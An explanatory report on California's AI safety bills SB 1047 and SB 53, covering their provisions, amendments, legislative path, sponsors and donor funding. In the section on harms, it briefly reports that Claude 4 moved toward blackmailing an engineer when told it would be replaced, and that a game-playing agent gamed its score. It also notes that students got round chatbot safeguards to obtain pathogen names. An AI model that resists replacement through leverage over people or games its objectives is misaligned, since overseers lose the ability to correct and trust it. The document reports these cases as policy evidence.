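# California's SB 1047 and SB 53 as tests of philanthropically funded AI safety legislation

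## How California makes law and how nonprofits take part

SB 1047 and SB 53 are two California bills on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored both. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models and let the state sue them. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. SB 53 is narrower and mostly about openness. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

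People who fund or run AI safety campaigns compare SB 1047 and SB 53 because both were California bills with the same author, under the same governor, and sponsored by nonprofits. Two of the three groups that sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53. The bills had different provisions and different outcomes. The political circumstances had also changed, which complicates the comparison, because Governor Newsom had convened a group of experts on the subject and received its report between the two bills.

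### Frontier models and the harms at issue

Developers train a modern AI model by running a very large mathematical function over huge quantities of text and other data and adjusting the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. A foundation model is a trained model with broad abilities that others can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at any given time. They are generally also the ones that took the most computation to train, because progress in the field has come mainly from using more of it, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for one of the bill's last hearings.

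Both bills therefore set a threshold of 10^26 for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The figure is a total, although the committee's analysis in one place calls it operations per second. A processor that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach it, and ten thousand of them working together would need about four months. SB 1047 also added a cost test of $100 million. It called a model over the threshold a "covered model", while SB 53 uses the term "frontier model".

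Compute is an attractive yardstick because a developer knows how much it plans to use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* described a model above the threshold as substantially more powerful than any that then existed. In its 2024 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise wrote of "models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". By September 2025, the same committee had cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times the training compute of 2023.

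Both bills address harms that are rare and very large. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk". Each bill sets its own thresholds for casualties and damage, but they list similar dangers.

One danger is that AI could help people make weapons that can kill on a mass scale. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an MIT classroom exercise in which students without specialised training spent an hour with several chatbots, got round the safeguards and obtained the names of four candidate pandemic pathogens, with guidance on producing them. Nobody tried to make anything, so the exercise shows what the chatbots would disclose but not how far a novice would get in a laboratory. The committee also cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare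 agents within six hours. That system was a specialised tool rather than a general-purpose model, so a rule about frontier models would not necessarily cover it.

Cyberattacks are another risk. A model that can find and exploit software weaknesses without expert help lowers the skill an attacker needs and lets one person attack many targets, including power grids.

Loss of control means that a system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. In the simplest example in the committee's analysis, a program learning to play a boat-racing game circled a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. In a more recent test of Anthropic's Claude 4, researchers gave the model information that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model moved towards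 blackmailing him. Some of these experiments were designed to draw out bad behaviour. In September 2025 the committee's staff called the evidence on deceptive or rogue AI small but growing, and said that experts disagreed considerably about the risk.

To describe the legislators' position, the staff borrowed the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts. A government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. The two bills differ mainly on how much a state should demand of companies under that uncertainty.

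### The route of a bill

Every California bill has an author, who must be a member of the legislature. Many also have a sponsor, an outside organisation that proposes the bill, helps to draft it, finds witnesses and campaigns for it. (In Congress and on national bill-tracking sites, "sponsor" usually means a legislator.) Sponsors are named publicly. When Wiener's office announced SB 1047, it named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California as the bill's sponsors. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a Senate floor analysis, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of SB 53.

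A bill can begin as little more than a statement of purpose. In September 2023 Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill" that stated the legislature's intent to regulate AI safety but could not move through the normal process at that stage of the year. Lawmakers use intent bills to collect reactions before they write the full text, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. SB 53 started the same way. The operative text of its first version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), was one sentence of intent that referred to the expert group Newsom had set up after the veto.

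The bill then goes to policy committees, where staff write an analysis, witnesses testify, and members press the author for amendments. If the bill would cost the state money, it must also pass the appropriations committee, which places more expensive bills on a "suspense file" and later decides on them in a batch. A bill can die there with little public explanation. If the full house passes the bill, it goes through committees and a floor vote in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence.

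SB 53 went through all these stages, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Two Senate policy committees approved it in March and April 2025, each by a vote of 13–0. It stayed on the Senate's suspense file for a month, and the full Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. The Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees took it up in July, and its appropriations committee released it on 29 August. After Wiener amended the bill on 5 September, the Assembly sent it back to the privacy committee for another hearing. The bill then passed the Assembly 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate concurred 29–8 the next day.

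Most of the argument takes place in committee. *SB 1047* (2024), a page in CalMatters' bill database, lists recorded discussions of 55 minutes in the Assembly's privacy committee and 42 in its judiciary committee, compared with four minutes on the Senate floor in May, 15 on the Assembly floor in August and two for the Senate's final vote. Groups that want to change a bill's wording have usually succeeded or failed well before the floor vote.

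Then the bill goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The legislature passes hundreds of bills at the end of its year, and the governor must decide on them by a fixed deadline, which in 2024 was 30 September (CalChamber, 2024). Most bills he signs take effect on the following 1 January, but urgency, tax and budget measures take effect immediately.

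Vetoes are fairly common in California, so SB 1047's was not in itself unusual. Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the roughly 1,200 bills he received in 2024, up from 15% in 2023 and less than 8% in 2021 (CalMatters, 2024). He usually cites policy, redundancy or cost, but CalMatters reported that he also blocks bills that are controversial or that powerful interests oppose.

The legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members, but it very rarely does. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with 30 votes but the Assembly with only 48, so an override would have required six more Assembly votes and Democrats willing to defy a governor of their own party. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly File* (2024), the official list of pending business, members have 60 days to take up a veto, not counting joint recess, and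 the two-year session ended on 30 November 2024. Any later attempt had to start as a new bill.

### How a donor's money reaches a bill

The federal tax code shapes most of the ways a philanthropist can support a bill. Section 501(c)(3) covers charities, including foundations, research institutes and most well-known nonprofits. Donors may deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the law restricts lobbying. A public charity may not make lobbying a substantial part of its activities. If it chooses to have the limit measured in dollars, it may spend 20% of its first $500,000 in annual spending on lobbying and a shrinking share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. Private foundations face a tighter rule. They pay a penalty tax on grants they earmark for lobbying, though they can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying.

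These limits restrict charities less than they seem to, because much of the work that helps a bill is not legally lobbying. A charity can use tax-deductible donations to publish research on AI risk, brief journalists, train policy staff and issue a balanced analysis of pending legislation. It uses some of its lobbying allowance when it asks a legislator to vote a particular way, or asks the public to urge a legislator to do so.

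Advocacy organisations under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of their mission, but their donors get no charitable deduction. Many charities have a (c)(4) partner with separate accounts and some of the same people. These partners often have "Action" in their names, as with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Donors who want to pay for the campaign itself, rather than the ideas behind it, normally give to a (c)(4).

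Some of the money pays for contract lobbyists in Sacramento, who represent several clients at a time. A small organisation may have a good policy argument but not know which committee consultant is writing the bill's analysis or which member would drop an objection in exchange for an amendment, so it hires a lobbyist who does. Advocates also commission polls. A poll in which most voters favour an AI safety law makes it somewhat safer politically for a legislator to support it and gives reporters something to write about, but the result depends a good deal on the wording, which the side paying for the poll chooses.

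### What disclosure shows

California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to file public reports every quarter. The reports list how much the organisation spent and which bills and agencies, including the governor's office, it tried to influence. CalMatters (2024) found from state data that all interests together spent nearly $168 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024, a record, and nearly $420 million over the first nine months of the year.

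In these reports, an employer must state its total spending for the quarter, but not how much went to SB 1047 or any other bill, so the total can be misleading. Google, which was lobbying against SB 1047 at the time, reported more than $10.7 million for that summer, the largest quarterly sum in a decade. But $9.75 million of it went to two associations, which ran an advertising campaign against two bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. The remaining $1 million or so covered all of Google's other lobbying that quarter, and there is no way to tell how much of it concerned AI safety.

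The same gap affects the nonprofits, whose funding is also hard to trace. A lobbying report identifies the organisation that paid the lobbyist but not the organisation's donors, and federal law does not require a (c)(4) to name them publicly. Foundations list each grant recipient in their public annual tax returns, but these tend to appear long after the vote, and listing a grant as "general support" doesn't show which bill it helped, if any. An exact figure for what either side spent on one of these bills can come only from the spender, and any other figure is an estimate.

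### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener announces the intent bill SB 294 |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes SB 1047, 32–1 |
| 15 August 2024 | Wiener accepts major amendments to SB 1047 |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes SB 1047, 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | The Senate concurs in the amendments, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
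| 30 November 2024 | The legislative session ends without an override |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 as an intent bill |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes SB 53, 37–0 |
| 17 June 2025 | The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after the veto, publishes its final report |
| 12 September 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53, 59–7 |
| 13 September 2025 | The Senate concurs in the amendments, 29–8 |
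| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

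## What SB 1047 would have required

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between its introduction and the final votes, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a log of the bill's versions and hearings. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text, the version sent to Governor Newsom. He vetoed it, so no developer had to follow it and no court interpreted its terms.

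To see how the enrolled version of SB 1047 would have worked, suppose a company plans to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and the computing would cost $150 million at market prices.

### Coverage

The company's model would have been a covered model because its training cost of $150 million and its 2 × 10^26 operations both exceed the bill's thresholds. The company would have had to calculate that cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, without counting salaries or what it actually paid for its own chips. The bill would not have covered the model if the same run had cost $90 million, or if the company had spent $150 million on fewer than 10^26 operations.

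The $100 million cost figure would have risen with inflation. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure by regulation and revised it every year, but it would have had no power to change the cost figure.

### Before training

The company would have needed cybersecurity good enough to stop anyone, including highly skilled attackers with significant resources ("advanced persistent threats"), from stealing, misusing or dangerously modifying the model. It would also have needed to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", stopping the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. Before doing so, it would have had to consider whether the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

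The main document SB 1047 would have required was a safety and security protocol describing how the company would test the model for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it would use, when it would order a full shutdown and how it could change the protocol. The tests would have had to account for what other people might later do to the model, such as giving it new tools or removing its safeguards. The protocol's rules would also have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them.

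Senior staff would have been responsible for carrying out the protocol as written, so a company that ignored its protocol would have broken the law. The company would also have had to review the protocol every year and publish it, leaving out only trade secrets, legally confidential information and anything that would endanger public safety. The Attorney General could have asked for the full version. But the company would not have needed government approval of the protocol before training started. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the June 2024 staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system.

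### Before release

After training the model, the company would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. It would have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and make sure investigators could trace the model's actions back to the model.

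The bill's central prohibition would have stopped the company from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same test would have applied to the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. For example, the company would have had to apply the test before its engineers used the model to write software. The company would have made this judgement first, and the Attorney General could have challenged it afterwards.

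The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, resulting in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
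- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The $500 million threshold did not apply to harm from weapons, which instead had to cause mass casualties, a term the bill did not define. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, wanted the $500 million figure removed, but it stayed in. The institute argued that developers could hardly tell from early tests whether a cyberattack would cause $500 million in damage or somewhat less, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing.

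The bill did not count harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier version exempted any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, since the maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee narrowed the exemption to harm caused by information available elsewhere.

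### Audits and reports

The company would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing the model or putting it to use, and again every year. The statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, would have had to cover the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them even if everyone followed it.

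From 1 January 2026, the company would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The state's binding rules for these audits would not have been due until a year later, so the first auditors would have had only general best practice to follow.

The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Incidents included the theft or escape of the model's weights, a critical failure of the controls around it, and the model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested. An incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The harm did not need to have happened, so the theft of a model's weights could have triggered a report before the thief used them.

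### Fine-tuning and open weights

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data, usually to adapt it to a particular job. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download. The bill therefore needed a rule for when responsibility passed from the original developer to the person who had changed the model.

Another firm that fine-tuned the company's model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on all the duties. At the prices in this example, that much computing would cost $22.5 million, so any firm that reached the compute threshold would also have passed the cost threshold. The cost threshold would have become important if computing became much cheaper or the state lowered the compute threshold. It would have let small firms adapt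 a large open model without becoming regulated developers.

Below those limits, the original company generally kept responsibility for modified copies, which the bill called "covered model derivatives". But read literally, the final definition includes a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out most of what users of open models do. The June version did not have this gap. A court might have had to decide whether the legislature intended the gap, especially since the protocol still had to address the risks of later modifications.

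### Cloud providers, employees and state bodies

SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out very large computing clusters, capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would take about 23 days to train the model in this example. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing.

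SB 1047 would have let employees report to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that their employer was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground would have applied even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and nobody had broken any law. The bill would have barred developers from preventing these reports or retaliating against employees who made them. The same protections would have covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Developers would also have had to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who complained.

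A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance. The governor would have appointed five members, including experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and one member each from industry and the open-source community. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The bill would have barred members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

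The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and others access to resources that only large companies could afford. A consortium of 14 people would first have drawn up a plan, including the cost, but only if the legislature set aside money in a later budget.

### Enforcement

The Attorney General could sue over any violation of the bill. To fine a developer for breaching its safety duties, however, the state had to show that the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that it posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. These fines could apply only from 1 January 2026.

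The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30%. The company in this example could have been fined up to $15 million and then up to $45 million. The violation had to have caused harm, but not necessarily a critical harm. In principle, an injury to one person would have been enough.

The state could not have fined a company for failing to publish its protocol unless the failure caused harm or put someone in imminent danger. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to declare that the company had broken the law, or to issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. The enrolled text did not make either remedy depend on harm, but California courts grant injunctions only for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, as the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author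 Amendments Overview* explains.

After a disaster, a company might have owed more in damages than in fines. The Attorney General could also have sought compensation and punitive damages, which were not subject to the percentage caps. The company could not have used its contracts to pass this liability on to customers, and ordinary negligence law would still have applied. Cloud operators and auditors would have faced lower penalties, with up to $50,000 for an operator's first violation and up to $10 million in total for a series of related violations.

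The outcome of a lawsuit would have depended heavily on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill would have required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer that matched its competitors would have had a useful defence but could still have lost if the whole industry was careless.

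### How the text changed in 2024

The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in early April, dated 20 March, worked rather differently.

| Subject | March 2024 text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance on common tests | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The Attorney General, the Government Operations Agency and a board |
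| Developer's filings | Safety determinations certified under penalty of perjury | A signed statement of compliance, without the perjury clause |
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous abilities; by June, "reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Maximum fines | 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labour | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost |
| Court orders | Expressly included shutdown and deletion of a model | Injunctions in general, with no mention of shutdown or deletion |

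Under the March text, a developer would have had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had dangerous abilities or would come close to having them. A developer that made this determination would have been exempt from most of the other duties. Wiener later renamed this the "limited duty exemption". He agreed to remove it at the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. Removing it made the bill stricter in one respect, since every developer of a covered model would now have to prepare a protocol and assess the risks.

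The same committee amendments removed a ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, leaving only the ban on using or releasing one. They would also have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The enrolled text brought audits forward to 2026 but dropped the certificate, so an auditor could criticise a developer but not delay a release.

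Wiener announced the best-known amendments on 15 August, after discussions with industry. He said they addressed the industry's core concerns but did not include every requested change, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

One of these amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' filings, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, accredited auditors and charged fees to cover its costs. Under the bill as amended in August, filings would have gone straight to the Attorney General, and the Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations. The duties on developers remained, but the state would have had no specialist office to routinely check whether companies were meeting them.

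Removing the perjury clause reduced the personal risk for executives. According to the sponsors' overview, the ordinary law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply instead. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, had objected that developers would have to certify their models' safety under threat of criminal liability, with a degree of certainty that was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Perjury generally requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not normally have been a crime, but an executive might still reasonably have hesitated to sign.

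The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is harder to assess. The June text required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The bill specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty, but courts would have had little guidance on what it did mean. Reasonable care is the familiar standard in negligence cases. It concerns the developer's conduct, so a company that took sensible precautions could have complied even if a disaster followed. This favors developers, although the June wording already fell well short of requiring a guarantee.

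The August changes also narrowed what the state could do before harm occurred. Tech Policy Press describes the amendment as cutting the Attorney General's ability to seek civil penalties at that stage, though the enrolled text kept them for imminent threats. The March text had limited court orders for shutdown or deletion to cases of harm or imminent risk. The enrolled text dropped both the named remedies and that limit, and relied on the general law of injunctions.

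### Objections to the text

Many critics thought the bill was too vague for companies to know whether they were complying. The March text required developers to follow "covered guidance", which included industry best practices and standards from unnamed bodies. A coalition led by CalChamber argued that nobody yet knew what these practices and standards were. Wiener replied that the wording was deliberately open because the field was still developing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff partly agreed with the critics. They noted that reasonableness is a common legal standard, but said the bill used it in so many definitions that it was "arguably overly vague".

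The coalition also misread the March text as trapping developers, claiming that they would have to prove a model safe before training it but could not test it until they had trained it. The staff pointed out that developers only had to decide whether they could make the determination, and that those who could not, probably most of them, could go ahead with safeguards. By August, the determination had been removed, and developers only had to "consider" outside guidance. This made the enrolled text clearer, but it still had no standard for when a risk became unreasonable, so courts would have had to set one, perhaps after the first serious accident.

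The coalition also objected to using a model's size as a measure of its danger, saying that small models could be more dangerous than large ones and that any threshold would be obsolete within a year. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill. Wiener answered that average performance rises predictably with training compute, and that the largest models of the time had used only about 10^25 operations. Above 10^26, he argued, developers would be dealing with untested abilities. On this view, the threshold only identified which models needed to be tested for danger.

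Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that the computing threshold could prove too high or too low. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, and models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. Annual updates were a reasonable remedy, but they would not have helped with the cost test. If the price of computing halved, a company could train a $150 million model for $75 million and avoid the bill.

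CalChamber also argued that liability should rest with the person who misuses a model, since a developer cannot foresee every misuse. The bill deliberately made developers partly responsible for what others did with their models, because its supporters were worried about people using them to build weapons. But a developer would have been liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm and it had broken one of its duties. For safeguards, the duty was to take reasonable care, so a company would have had a good defence if a determined attacker got round reasonable safeguards.

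This defence would have been harder to use for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor their use or withdraw them later. The early debate was mostly about the shutdown requirement, which many open-source developers took to mean a built-in kill switch. The June amendments clarified that it applied only to copies the developer controlled, which largely resolved the objection.

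Fine-tuning was a more serious problem. The committee's staff cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process), were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer could remain responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety under any amount of fine-tuning below that threshold. They proposed that the state update the threshold as evidence accumulated.

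This would not have mattered for most open models, because they cost far less than $100 million to train or could not do catastrophic harm. But if a company's tests showed that its $150 million model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a stranger could cheaply remove the safeguards, the company would have struggled to justify publishing the weights. Supporters of the bill could regard that as its purpose, while defenders of open models could reasonably reply that the bill amounted to a ban on open release in such cases.

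## Who sponsored and funded the two bills

Three nonprofits sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The last two also sponsored SB 53, but a newer group, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Action Fund. The best-documented funding went to the Action Fund and its charitable partner, the Center for AI Safety. Much of it came from the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

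### The sponsors of SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity run by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, researches severe risks from AI and supports people who want to work on them. It is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its lobbying partner, the Action Fund, had been on the federal register of lobbying clients since September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so the fund's work was never confined to California. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, spoke for it when Newsom vetoed the bill.

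Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, on safety, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose 2024 account of the campaign relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. Opponents accused him of a conflict of interest because he held shares in an AI company, and he gave away about $20 million of equity. That removed the most direct way he could have profited from the bill, but it did not change who funded his organisations.

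Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice as a youth group in 2020, when she was a teenager in California. By 2024 it claimed a thousand young members on every inhabited continent. It later shortened its name to Encode, but the old name still appears in some official documents on SB 53.

Economic Security California Action had a different priority, which was for the benefits of AI to reach more people. It belongs to Economic Security Project Action, a progressive organisation known mainly for promoting guaranteed income, and InfluenceWatch, a conservative database of advocacy groups, also lists it as a subsidiary. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, described SB 1047 as a check on wealthy technology companies, while Calvin spoke of catastrophic threats that might arrive quickly. These arguments would appeal to different legislators and probably to different donors.

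### What the sponsors contributed to the text

Wiener was interested in the subject before the formal campaign began. *The New York Times*, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, traced the idea to "A.I. salons" he attended in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Astral Codex Ten adds that someone asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, who took her explanation to heart. Both accounts are anecdotal, but they fit the public record, since Wiener had announced his intent bill, SB 294, by September 2023.

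The sponsors contributed different things to the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, Economic Security California Action's parent organisation came up with CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and somebody struck a deal to combine it with the safety provisions. The enrolled text is consistent with such a deal, since the cluster and the safety duties could each have been carried out without the other. Combining them gave an organisation concerned with economic inequality a reason to campaign for a bill about catastrophic risk.

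It is harder to establish who wrote the safety provisions. Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (2024) that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted SB 1047, but did not say who had drafted what. Astral Codex Ten credits the three sponsors with much of the bill's detail, but only guesses that the Center for AI Safety supplied technical expertise.

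The amendments of June and August 2024 show that the sponsors did not control the final draft of SB 1047, whoever wrote the first one. Measuring their influence on the drafting would require comparing their original proposal with the February 2024 text, then following each clause through ten rounds of amendment.

### A different sponsor for SB 53

The Secure AI Project took the Action Fund's place among the three sponsors of SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed all three in its July 2025 analysis and again in September. Because the Secure AI Project works on AI safety policy, the coalition kept roughly the same balance, with two groups from AI safety or close to it and one from progressive economic policy.

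The people behind the two bills also overlapped more than the sponsor lists suggest. Calvin, who had represented the Action Fund on SB 1047, moved to Encode and worked on SB 53 there. SB 53 also kept CalCompute, the provision Economic Security California Action had brought to SB 1047. The change of sponsor therefore does little by itself to explain why SB 53 passed.

The Action Fund received further support from Tallinn in 2025, after its sponsorship had ended. This is one reason not to count all giving to AI safety groups that year as spending on SB 53.

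### Grants from Open Philanthropy

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give most of their money through their foundation, Good Ventures. For years they relied on Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, to recommend where it should go. The two organisations each publish a database of grants, and the same grant can appear in both, so adding the two together counts some of the money twice.

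Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to the Center for AI Safety between November 2022 and October 2023, worth about $12.5 million in total. The largest was $5.16 million in general support, which Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* describes as funding for technical research and building the field. A second general grant of about $4 million followed in April 2023, and by then Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* had added "advocacy" to the description of the charity's work.

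The $12.5 million includes a $1.43 million grant that was not legislative spending. According to Good Ventures, the grant, made in February 2023, paid for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on making AI systems resistant to attack, and prizes at a machine learning conference.

The last grant matters most for SB 1047 because of its timing. Good Ventures dates it to October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill. Open Philanthropy called the $1,866,559 an "exit grant", a final payment to help the charity adjust to losing a funder, and expected it to cover about a year of operations. That year included nearly the whole SB 1047 campaign. Moskovitz's money was therefore probably helping to keep the charity running while its partner lobbied in Sacramento, even though the funder had decided to leave before the bill was introduced.

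Tax rules limited how much of that money could have gone into direct lobbying. A charity that spent exactly $1,866,559 in a year and had chosen to have its lobbying limit measured in dollars could spend 20% of the first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remaining $366,559. That comes to about $243,000, or 13% of the grant. The Center for AI Safety had other income, so its limit would have been higher, and it may have spent none of its allowance on SB 1047.

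### Grants from Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises rounds of grant recommendations. Twelve evaluators took part in the 2025 round, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Each evaluator states how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, given what the applicant has already received. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and the fund combines the answers into a list of recommended grants. The fund expected the 2025 round to distribute $34.92 million.

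Tallinn's money went to both the charity and the Action Fund. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.6 million to the Action Fund. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and many AI safety donors belong to it. The post also said that neither organisation was receiving money from Open Philanthropy, which is consistent with the exit grant. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* lists a grant of about $1 million from Tallinn in 2024. This is probably the same money as the $1.1 million, though the site marks the entry as needing attention.

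Longterm Wiki, which automatically copies the fund's list, shows $772,000 for the Action Fund and $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety in 2025. Together, these amounts make up about 3% of the round.

The same fund publishes another set of figures that are easy to misread. To attract other donors, it calculates what its evaluators would have recommended if they had had more money to distribute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists these results for budgets that were $5 million and $15 million larger:

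| Organisation | With $5 million more | With $15 million more |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $110,000 | $220,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $170,000 |

These are suggestions to other donors, not payments, but they show that evaluators advising a major AI safety donor thought two of SB 53's three sponsors deserved more money in the year the bill passed. The third, Economic Security California Action, is not on the list. The Action Fund's $840,000 was the third-largest figure in the $15 million column, so the evaluators still valued its work after SB 1047 failed.

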